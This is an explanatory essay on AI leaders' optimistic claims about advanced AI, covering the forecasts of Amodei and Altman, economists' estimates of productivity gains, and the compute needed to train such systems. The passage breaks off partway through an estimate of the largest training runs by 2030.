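# Optimistic timelines and resource needs for advanced AI: the claims, the critiques and how they are tested

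## What AI leaders claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Optimistic claims about advanced AI come mostly from the people who run the companies that build it. They expect AI to match or pass human experts at most mental work within a few years, and they expect enormous gains for medicine and the economy. They want computing and electricity on the scale of national power systems to bring this about. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both made this case in their own writing. Economists, forecasters, energy analysts and other computer scientists dispute parts of it, though often not the same parts.

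In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a coming kind of AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guessed that it could help biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He thought this progress might include the elimination of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

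Altman's *Abundant Intelligence*, a short post from September 2025, is mostly about the supply of computing. He suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that a world short of computing would have to choose between the two. So he wanted a factory able to "produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". His later claims were no more modest. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported him saying in December 2026 that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

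### Four statements in one

Both men mix four claims together: what AI will be able to do, what benefits will follow, what it will need, and when it will come. Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, an AI might reason better than every living biologist but still have to wait for mice to age in an experiment.

Amodei discusses ability and benefit carefully in his essay but covers computing and timing only briefly. He says in a parenthesis that the computing clusters he expects by about 2027 would be large enough to run millions of copies of such an AI. He writes that the AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer, and then sets the question aside. The five to ten years in which he expects progress in biology to be compressed begin only once the AI exists, so even a perfect forecast of the benefit would not show when it would arrive.

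Altman's post has the opposite emphasis. He gives exact figures in gigawatts but describes AI's future abilities only as what will result if it "stays on the trajectory that we think it will". The only timing he gives is that reaching a gigawatt a week will take "years". In an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he also doubted that AI companies had done "a great job of explaining to people" why the possible harms are worth accepting. He caricatured the message people hear as being that a model may cure cancer some day and that they will have no job.

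People who encounter these claims together tend to accept or reject them all, and then treat evidence for one as support for another. A computer-checked proof of a hard theorem is some evidence about AI's ability but very little about clinical trials. A signed electricity contract shows that a company expects to need the power, but the company may be wrong.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. A system that could take over the ordinary desk work of an accounts office and of a software firm alike would be well on the way. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter and to the one that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, adopt, except that theirs covers work in general, with no restriction to the cognitive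 kind. Their study, for the American research organisation RAND, surveys the methods by which people forecast AGI. (Language models wrote most of the draft; the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in circulation, some much harder to satisfy than others. One requires AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" requires a change in the world as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever the machine's abilities. Surveys often use "high-level machine intelligence", which the RAND study itself defines inconsistently, first as machines that outperform humans at every task and elsewhere as machines that do most professions as well as a typical person. The choice of term can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level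 machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

Amodei finds the term "AGI" imprecise and overhyped, and prefers "powerful AI". By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which can use a computer in every way a remote worker can and work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but could direct robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at once, separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system could spend weeks working on a disease, planning the research, ordering materials and directing laboratory staff.

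Powerful AI is a higher bar than AGI, and its definition includes a number of copies. One brilliant system that filled an entire data centre could count as AGI but would fall short of powerful AI, because nobody could run a million copies of it. A claim about powerful AI is therefore a claim about hardware as well as ability.

Models can also meet some parts of the definition before others. Amodei's examples of Nobel-level intelligence begin with proving unsolved theorems. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 companion to the first essay, said that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. The topics of the Cheeky Pint interview in October included OpenAI's internal work on proving problems like Navier–Stokes, the equations of fluid flow. Progress in mathematics does not establish how far a model can also run a laboratory.

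Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Training is building a model, and inference is running it for users. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at a site in Abilene, Texas, and the model performs inference each time it answers a user. The same machines can do either, and Amodei gets his figure of millions of copies by assuming that the training cluster will switch to inference once the model is finished.

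A company can therefore want more compute for two reasons, to make a better model or to serve more customers. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) connects the two in what the company calls a flywheel, in which more compute gives better models, better models attract more use, use brings in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Each step is an empirical claim, but that use brings in revenue is a different kind of claim from that more compute gives better models.

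Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A two-kilowatt kettle that runs for half an hour uses one kilowatt-hour of energy. At the scale of data centres, the unit of power is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, and the unit of energy is the terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours. A data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours.

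Altman's "10 gigawatts of compute" measures computing by the electricity it draws. This makes some sense when electricity is hard to get, and *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of a July interview, reports that he named transistors and electricity as the main physical bottlenecks to abundant intelligence. But the gigawatt is an imprecise unit for computing because newer chips do more operations per watt, so ten gigawatts supports more computing with each generation. The phrase also leaves out how long the machines would run. Ten gigawatts comes to about 7 TWh over a month and 876 TWh over ten years. Without a duration from Altman, readers can't tell how much computing he thinks a cure for cancer might take.

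The gigawatt a week is easier to quantify, at 52 GW of new capacity a year. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei roughly estimated that the whole industry would build 10 to 15 GW that year. Altman's factory alone would produce about three to five times as much a year.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

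Sarma and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over AI dates comes from people predicting different events. In their example, one person predicts "AGI by 2030" and another predicts "no major labor impact until 2045", and both could be right. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages.

Capability is reached when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment comes when people have built that ability into products and working routines that many others use. Transformation begins when the effects show up at scale in things like productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation.

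Both predictions would come true if a laboratory built AGI in 2030 and the effects took fifteen years to appear in national statistics. The laboratory might spend some time testing the system before releasing it, and the law or the price might delay its use further. Firms would then have to change how they work, which they do at different speeds, and the statistics would show nothing unusual until many of them had done so.

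The RAND study has evidence both for and against it taking fifteen years. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

The company leaders also use the distinction, with shorter gaps. In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei explains how he can think both that AI may be more capable than everyone in one to two years and that it will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an August interview, reports Altman admitting that he expected a quick reshuffle of the software industry after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including himself. Even with OpenAI's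 own coding agent, Codex, available, he said he was still opening emails, copying and pasting, and keeping a to-do list as he had for twenty years.

Patel thinks that talk of slow adoption is often an excuse. He told Amodei that employers hire people all the time, even though a new employee takes far longer to settle in than an AI that can read a company's files in minutes, and is riskier to take on than another copy of a proven model. If firms are not handing work over to AI, he argued, perhaps the AI cannot do it. Amodei answered with the example of his company's coding tool. Developers can set it up with almost no effort, but large enterprises still adopt it months later than start-ups because legal and security staff have to approve it first and somebody has to arrange access for everyone.

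I would not expect the three stages to settle that exchange, and nor should anyone else.

 

The framework makes both forecasts coherent, but it also lets defenders excuse any failed claim about capability by saying that the ability exists and the world has been slow to use it. Testing the ability directly, on work that someone has actually given the system, avoids this problem.

The stage that matters depends on who is asking. A system that can break into well-defended networks is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if its maker never sells it. A labour ministry can watch employment figures and will usually have more time.

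### Forecasts, targets and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what is likely to happen, a target is what somebody is trying to make happen, and a scenario is what could happen if certain assumptions held. Company leaders make all three kinds of statement, sometimes within a paragraph, and journalists tend to report them all as predictions.

The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that the company set two research targets: a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, and a full autonomous researcher about a year and a half later. These targets are some evidence about the future because OpenAI will spend money on them, but a company can set a target it has only a modest chance of reaching.

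Forecasters also don't have to want what they predict. Amodei expects powerful AI soon, but in September 2026 he argued for delay. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports his belief that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Scenarios cause the most trouble because they often include numbers. To explain the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei asks the reader to suppose that 50 million geniuses appear somewhere in about 2027, but he doesn't predict that number. His figures for speed are also inconsistent. He defines powerful AI as working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but in the scenario he describes the geniuses as "hundreds of times faster" and, in the same sentence, has them take ten actions for each one of ours. The looseness of these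 figures doesn't weaken the thought experiment, but it would matter a good deal if someone used them to plan power stations.

| Statement | Kind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10, once powerful AI exists | Forecast, inside a scenario in which "everything goes right" | The state of medicine 5 to 10 years after such AI arrives |
| Amodei to Patel: a 90% chance of the "country of geniuses" within ten years | Forecast | Whether it exists by about 2036 |
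| Amodei: 50 million geniuses appear in about 2027 | Scenario | Whether the dangers follow from the premise |
| Altman: a gigawatt of new infrastructure every week | Target | Gigawatts that start running each year |
| Altman: ten gigawatts might cure cancer | Scenario | Nothing yet, without a method and a running time |
| The Decoder: OpenAI's autonomous AI researcher by early 2028 | Target | Whether OpenAI has one by then |

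Some statements fall between these kinds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei (2026) writes that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed pattern of models improving as their makers add compute. This conditional forecast would fail in an informative way if the laws held for two more years and powerful AI still did not appear. If the laws broke down first, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

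Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This approach is sensible for planning but poor for judging how good the forecasters are, because a scenario doesn't have to come true by its stated date.

### Who is arguing

Company leaders can see systems that outsiders cannot, but they also sell those systems. Amodei gave this commercial interest as a reason he had said so little about AI's benefits before 2024, because AI companies that talk about them can "come off like propagandists". Forecasters use surveys, prediction markets and models of compute growth to put dates and probabilities on AI, and most focus on the capability stage. Few of their forecasts about AGI have resolved, so their accuracy is hard to judge. Economists study how a given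 ability would affect output and jobs, and their numbers tend to be much smaller than the company leaders'. Energy analysts estimate how many gigawatts the chips will need and compare the result with what grids can deliver. Comparisons that reach the public are more vivid. *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025), for example, compares the power OpenAI plans to use with the combined consumption of New York City and San Diego.

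Sceptical computer scientists are the most varied group. Some doubt that present methods will lead to AGI. Loosely paraphrasing the computer scientist Rich Sutton, Patel put it to Amodei that a machine with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn a spreadsheet program. Others doubt that more intelligence would achieve as much as the optimists think. François Chollet, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, further polishing changes little, although he grants that clever humans have not reached that point.

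Chollet and Amodei agree more here than their conclusions suggest. Amodei also writes of diminishing returns to intelligence, which he says "isn't magic fairy dust", and he lists things that limit it, including the speed at which cells grow, missing data and people's unwillingness to change their habits. They disagree about how much more progress is possible before those limits slow it.

### From claim to test

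The four statements form a chain, so an error early in it carries through to the end. The first step is to assume the ability and ask how much benefit would follow. That ability requires compute, both to train the model and to run its copies, and the compute requires electricity. If the estimate of compute is three times too high, so is the estimate of electricity, unless the chips change. The electricity has to reach data centres that are actually running, which a company's announcement does not guarantee, and somebody has to pay for them out of revenue that customers may not provide. The date depends on how long the trends in ability and compute can continue, and wide use would come some time after a working system. The claims can also be tested without a model, because people have been making dated predictions about AI for years and many of those dates have passed.

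## How large the promised benefits could be

AI with the promised abilities would bring benefits by doing existing work faster or more cheaply, and by solving problems that people haven't been able to solve. The size of the benefits would depend a good deal on the work that AI cannot speed up. For example, biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and a building firm needs electricians however good its software is. Optimists and sceptics disagree about what share of work has such limits and how long the limits will last.

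### Amodei's case for faster biology

Amodei bases his tenfold figure for biology on his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things precisely, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or more. Sceptical biologists object that AI can analyse data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that runs its own experiments.

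His evidence is historical. The same few scientists tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects have often been small ones that few people believed in, so he doubts that a lack of money holds discovery back. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI biologists could pursue a lot of them at once.

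This history only partly supports Amodei. He picks discoveries that worked, and nobody keeps a list of the equally clever ideas that failed. Part of the delay over CRISPR also came from a lack of data, not insight, because biologists needed large collections of viral genomes to compare it with before they could tell what it did.

Amodei acknowledges several limits on how much AI could speed up progress. Animal experiments can take months and human ones years, and each often has to wait for the results of the last. Biological data are noisy and incomplete, some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and clinical trials have to meet legal requirements. He expects AI to work around some of these limits in time, for instance by finding ways to use cells in a dish for experiments that now need live animals. But they are why he limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup. He is open to the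 idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, because some rounds of experiments will always be necessary and each takes a minimum amount of time.

### The part that stays slow

The slow part of a job limits how much faster the whole job can go. If a share *f* of the job takes no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

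A drug programme might last ten years, six of them spent on clinical trials. If AI does the other four years' work instantly, *f* is 0.4 and the programme goes 1.7 times as fast, but it still takes six years. An AI that did the four years' work at ten times the usual speed would finish the programme in 6.4 years, so making the AI even faster could save less than five months. Speeding the programme up tenfold would require removing 90% of its time, which means shortening the trials too.

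Amodei thinks this is possible. In his view, trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. A large effect shows up sooner and in fewer patients, and regulators have faster procedures for drugs that have one. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He expects each drug to take about a year from start to finish, which for a ten-year programme is the 90% cut the formula requires.

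The vaccines were a favourable case, though, because infection was so common during the pandemic that researchers could soon count who had fallen ill. To test whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, they would have to wait until some of the untreated patients developed it, however good the drug was. Amodei sees the same difficulty with drugs against ageing. He guesses that the most important need is reliable biomarkers, measurements that change early and stand in for the outcome decades later. Researchers would have to show that a biomarker predicts the outcome, which could itself take years.

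The formula also leaves out how many programmes laboratories can run at once. It measures how long one programme takes, while Amodei's prediction is about how much progress accumulates. Suppose that AI lets laboratories start ten times as many programmes from the first day, with no time spent on design, and that older programmes finish at the usual rate. With six-year trials, no extra drugs arrive in the first six years. After ten years, medicine has gained 46 ordinary years' worth of new drugs, six from the old programmes and 40 from the new programmes that finish in the last four years. With one-year trials, the gain is 41 years' worth after five years and 91 after ten, which is close to Amodei's prediction of 50 to 100.

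Running programmes in parallel partly makes up for slow trials, but only late in the period, and it requires enough patients and clinics for ten times as many trials. If trials took six years, researchers who learn from one trial before designing the next would complete only one round in the decade. Amodei's "a few tries" would fit only if trials were much shorter.

### Results so far in mathematics and biology

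Mathematics has almost no slow part of this kind. A mathematician needs no cells or patients, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. If AI has the necessary ability, the gain should appear first in mathematics, and it has. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November 2026.

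The proof was one of many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and over sixty times the average pace of those years. The pace can't last, because the list has only 100 entries. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that show a conjecture to be false) made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding them.

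In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in a single day. Its model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced something publishable on roughly one in eleven. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Forty-two per cent come with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. When the paper was written, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

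These results are strong evidence for the first half of Amodei's argument, which depends on AI supplying ingenuity that the best people in a field lack or have too little time to apply. AI now does this in mathematics. The results don't show how fast a laboratory can work, and they have had little practical effect so far. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knows of no direct application for any of the October results. One of them is a new method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It improves on the standard method by so little that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon.

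Aaronson thinks it is a mistake to dwell on this. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that advances in mathematics eventually lead to advances in science and technology, and that if human mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would find uses for some of them. But a model can produce hundreds of papers far faster than people can understand them, so the time between proof and use may shrink much less than the time between question and proof. The alternative, as Aaronson notes, is to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

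The evidence from biology is thinner. OpenAI (2026), in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reported in November that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job usually done by specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News (2026), in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, put the success rate at about one in nine. Binding means that a protein sticks to the molecule its designer chose, which is an early step towards many drugs. This rate is useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs, because it needs only a few good ones. But binding does not establish that a protein is safe, survives in the body or affects a disease. Researchers can learn that only from experiments on animals and people, which take up most of a drug programme.

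Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Credit for the discovery is disputed. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

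If people steered the agents towards the answer, the episode is evidence of fast searching and much weaker evidence of independent discovery. Even if Anthropic is right on every point, nobody knew in early October what the enzymes do. In the history that Amodei relies on, that stage corresponds to the 1980s, when biologists had seen CRISPR in bacteria. The insight he considers valuable came 25 years later, when somebody worked out a use for it.

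### Acemoglu's multiplication

Optimists also promise benefits beyond better medicine, and economists have tried to estimate them. The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He estimates the effect on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. His method relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy.

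Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) applies the theorem to tasks. About 20% of American work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks that AI could affect. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all work. On those tasks he expects AI to save 27% of labour costs, a figure from experiments with early language models. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, about 0.53. Multiplying the three numbers gives the result:

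0.046 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI would make productivity 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07% a year. He suspects that even this is too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. His estimate for GDP is somewhat larger, since cheaper production also encourages firms to invest. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports it as a 1.1 to 1.6% increase over the decade.

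Acemoglu's multiplication is sound, and economists who expect far larger gains use much the same one. Cunningham (2025) sets out forecasts with their assumptions, including one in which AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and cognitive work accounts for 60% of the economy. This gives a gain of 18% over ten years, about 27 times Acemoglu's figure. The savings per task are similar in the two forecasts, at 30% and 27%. Most of the gap comes from the share of work that AI affects, which is 60% in the larger forecast and 4.6% in Acemoglu's, a factor of 13. A further factor of nearly two arises because Acemoglu multiplies the saving by 0.53, labour's share of the cost, and the larger forecast does not. The larger forecast also adds a percentage point to growth every year thereafter, assuming that more productive thinkers innovate faster. Acemoglu's calculation has no such term because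 it counts only savings on tasks that people already do.

Acemoglu's 4.6% therefore deserves the most scrutiny. If firms found AI worthwhile for all of the exposed 20%, the same calculation would give 2.9%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his result. Acemoglu's result is a defensible estimate of what the language models of 2023 would do for productivity over a decade, but it doesn't cover an AI that can do most cognitive work, which is the subject of the argument over "powerful AI".

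### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, accepts that AI may become extremely capable but still expects slow gains for a long time. He argues that production is like a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) summarises his article and retells the story behind the idea, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. One kind of rubber seal, the O-ring, turned brittle in the cold, and the shuttle was lost despite the quality of its other parts.

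Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a formula. They imagine that machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks while nothing else changes. The gain depends on *s*, the share of total cost that those tasks account for, and on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number for how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra software is no use at all to a firm that is short of electricians. At one or above, enough software could make up for having no electricians. With σ below one, output grows by this factor:

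(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is one and the formula becomes 1/(1 − *s*). This is the same formula as for the drug programme, except that *s* is a share of cost rather than time. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so an infinite supply of it would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain smaller.

The table applies their formula to three cases and shows how many times larger output becomes.

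| Work done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of cost | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| All cognitive labour, a third of cost | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.87 |
| Everything except 5% of cost | 3.6 | 20 | 100 |

The middle row is the closest to what AI leaders describe. Labour receives about two-thirds of national income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely with a computer. Automating all of that work perfectly raises output by 19% if σ is 0.3. This is a large gain, but only about as much as nine years of ordinary 2% growth would bring. The bottom row shows why small differences in σ cause large disagreements. If people still do the last 5% of work, output is 3.6 times larger with one value of σ and 100 times larger with another. If machines do that 5% as well, the formula puts no limit on output.

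Past growth gives some support to Jones's view. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth has not sped up. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, AI could be as important as electricity without changing the long-run growth rate.

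Jones and Tonetti also project future growth from past automation. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth came mainly from shifting tasks to machines. Had automation stopped in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then. In their projection, automation produces ideas, which produce more automation, so growth accelerates. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075, and by 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060. That happens only if people are no longer indispensable to any essential task.

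Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". In their own checks, halving the pace of automation that ChatGPT reported cuts the machines' minimum advantage across American business from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They label the draft preliminary, and the numbers differ between versions. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog critical of the projection, cites 13% growth by 2040 for the computer-industry case, while the March draft gives a little under 10%.

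Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by that year, mainly because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to the weight economists give to weak links. The two explanations are compatible because a weak link matters only as long as it lasts. Someone who expects AI and robots to take over the remaining tasks within fifteen years can therefore accept Jones's formula but reject his dates.

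Weak links may also mean that the dangers arrive before the benefits. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that damage to a single link can be very costly. A criminal with an AI that is superhuman only at software could attack the financial system long before the same AI raises national income much.

### How GATE produces explosive growth

Some models produce economic growth of more than 30% a year, which economists call explosive. One of the most detailed is *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In this model, investment in chips and research increases the computing available to AI, which enables AI to do a larger share of all tasks. Some of that computing runs "digital workers", which add to output, and part of the output is reinvested in chips and research. Growth can be this fast mainly because the number of digital workers can grow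 much faster than a human population.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the model's default settings, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do between 50% and 70%. They were surprised by how early this happens. They then turned on three frictions: companies invested less because competitors copied part of what they learned, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and workers who lost their tasks never moved to others. With these frictions, growth at 40% automation was still 12% a year, about the highest rate East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century.

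GATE also includes weak links. Its default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61 (the right-hand column of the table), roughly twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. That accounts for some of the gap. But Potlogea and Ho report that much stricter settings usually don't prevent a large acceleration, so the speed of automation must account for much of the rest. At GATE's elasticity, fully automating a third of all work raises output by 87%, which is 2% a year if the change takes thirty years and 13% a year if it takes five. With a σ of 0.3, the corresponding figures are 0.6% and 3.5%.

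GATE projects rapid growth because it assumes that any task can be automated with enough computing. Epoch AI acknowledges that this lets AI replace workers everywhere without robots, though in practice much of the work would require them. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists other omissions, including shortages of training data and laws that reserve work for human lawyers or judges. The model distinguishes between tasks, such as a plumber's and a translator's, only by how much computing they need. However, it also leaves out any discoveries AI might make outside computing, and faster science would add to growth.

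GATE is also far off on investment, which people can already observe. It put optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, while the largest single commitment at the time was about $500 billion. By default it has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They suggest that investors may be spending too little, but admit that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They conclude that it is hard to justify near-certainty either that explosive growth is impossible or that it will come. GATE supports the case against ruling out explosive growth well enough, but it has little value as a guide to dates because it treats a task as automated when AI becomes able to do it, and firms may take years to hand the task over.

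### What the national figures show

This acceleration is not yet visible in American productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That increase was at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since 1947, which is about 2% according to MIT.

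A figure so close to the average is evidence against any claim that AI has already transformed the economy. It also suggests that the country has not started on Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry path, which begins with income per person growing 4.2% a year. But it can't confirm Acemoglu's estimate, because an effect of less than 0.07% a year, or even one several times as large, would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the statistics. It is also little help in predicting the long run, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, the next 75 years look the same whether machines eventually do everything or never do the last few tasks.

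U.S. GDP grew at a 4.3% pace in the third quarter, according to the government's revised figure, compared with a long-run average of about 3% (Axios, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The upward revision reflected consumer spending and business investment driven by the construction of AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it, so this growth partly measures what AI costs.

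The statistics would also miss much of what Amodei hopes for. Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health could matter more to people than any effect of AI on growth, but national accounts record health mainly as spending. A cheap drug that prevented Alzheimer's disease would spare millions of families years of care, yet it could lower measured GDP for a while because many nursing homes would close.

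## How much computing advanced AI would need

Nobody has built AGI, so forecasters have to estimate how much compute it would need rather than measure it. They estimate the compute for training a model separately from the compute for running copies of it. Running is easier to estimate because it depends mostly on the model's size and speed. The training estimate depends on how ability grows with compute, and most of the debate is about that relationship.

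### What ten times more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the losses of several hundred models to a formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that training can't remove, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The other two terms are power laws, so multiplying N by ten divides its term by about 2.2, however large N already was. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to predict and four more to adjust the model.

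The table starts from Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team built to test their results, and scales parameters and tokens up together. The last column expresses the loss as the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
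| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16.3% |

Ten times more compute removes about 29% of the removable loss, and another tenfold increase removes the same share of what is left. The scaling law therefore has diminishing returns, and companies knew this when they started spending billions on scaling. They were betting that small improvements in loss would bring large improvements in ability, because the tokens a good model still gets wrong include ones that take understanding to predict, such as the result of a calculation.

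That expectation has mostly proved correct, but the formula doesn't show how much compute AGI would need. It gives the compute needed to reach any chosen loss, and nobody knows what loss AGI would require.

### The largest training runs by 2030

Estimating how much compute companies will have is easier than estimating how much advanced AI would need. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest training run in its summary used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

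Five more years at that rate would give a run of 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in mid-2030. If a run lasts 100 days and each H100-equivalent achieves 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations a second, Grok 4 would have needed about 145,000 of them.

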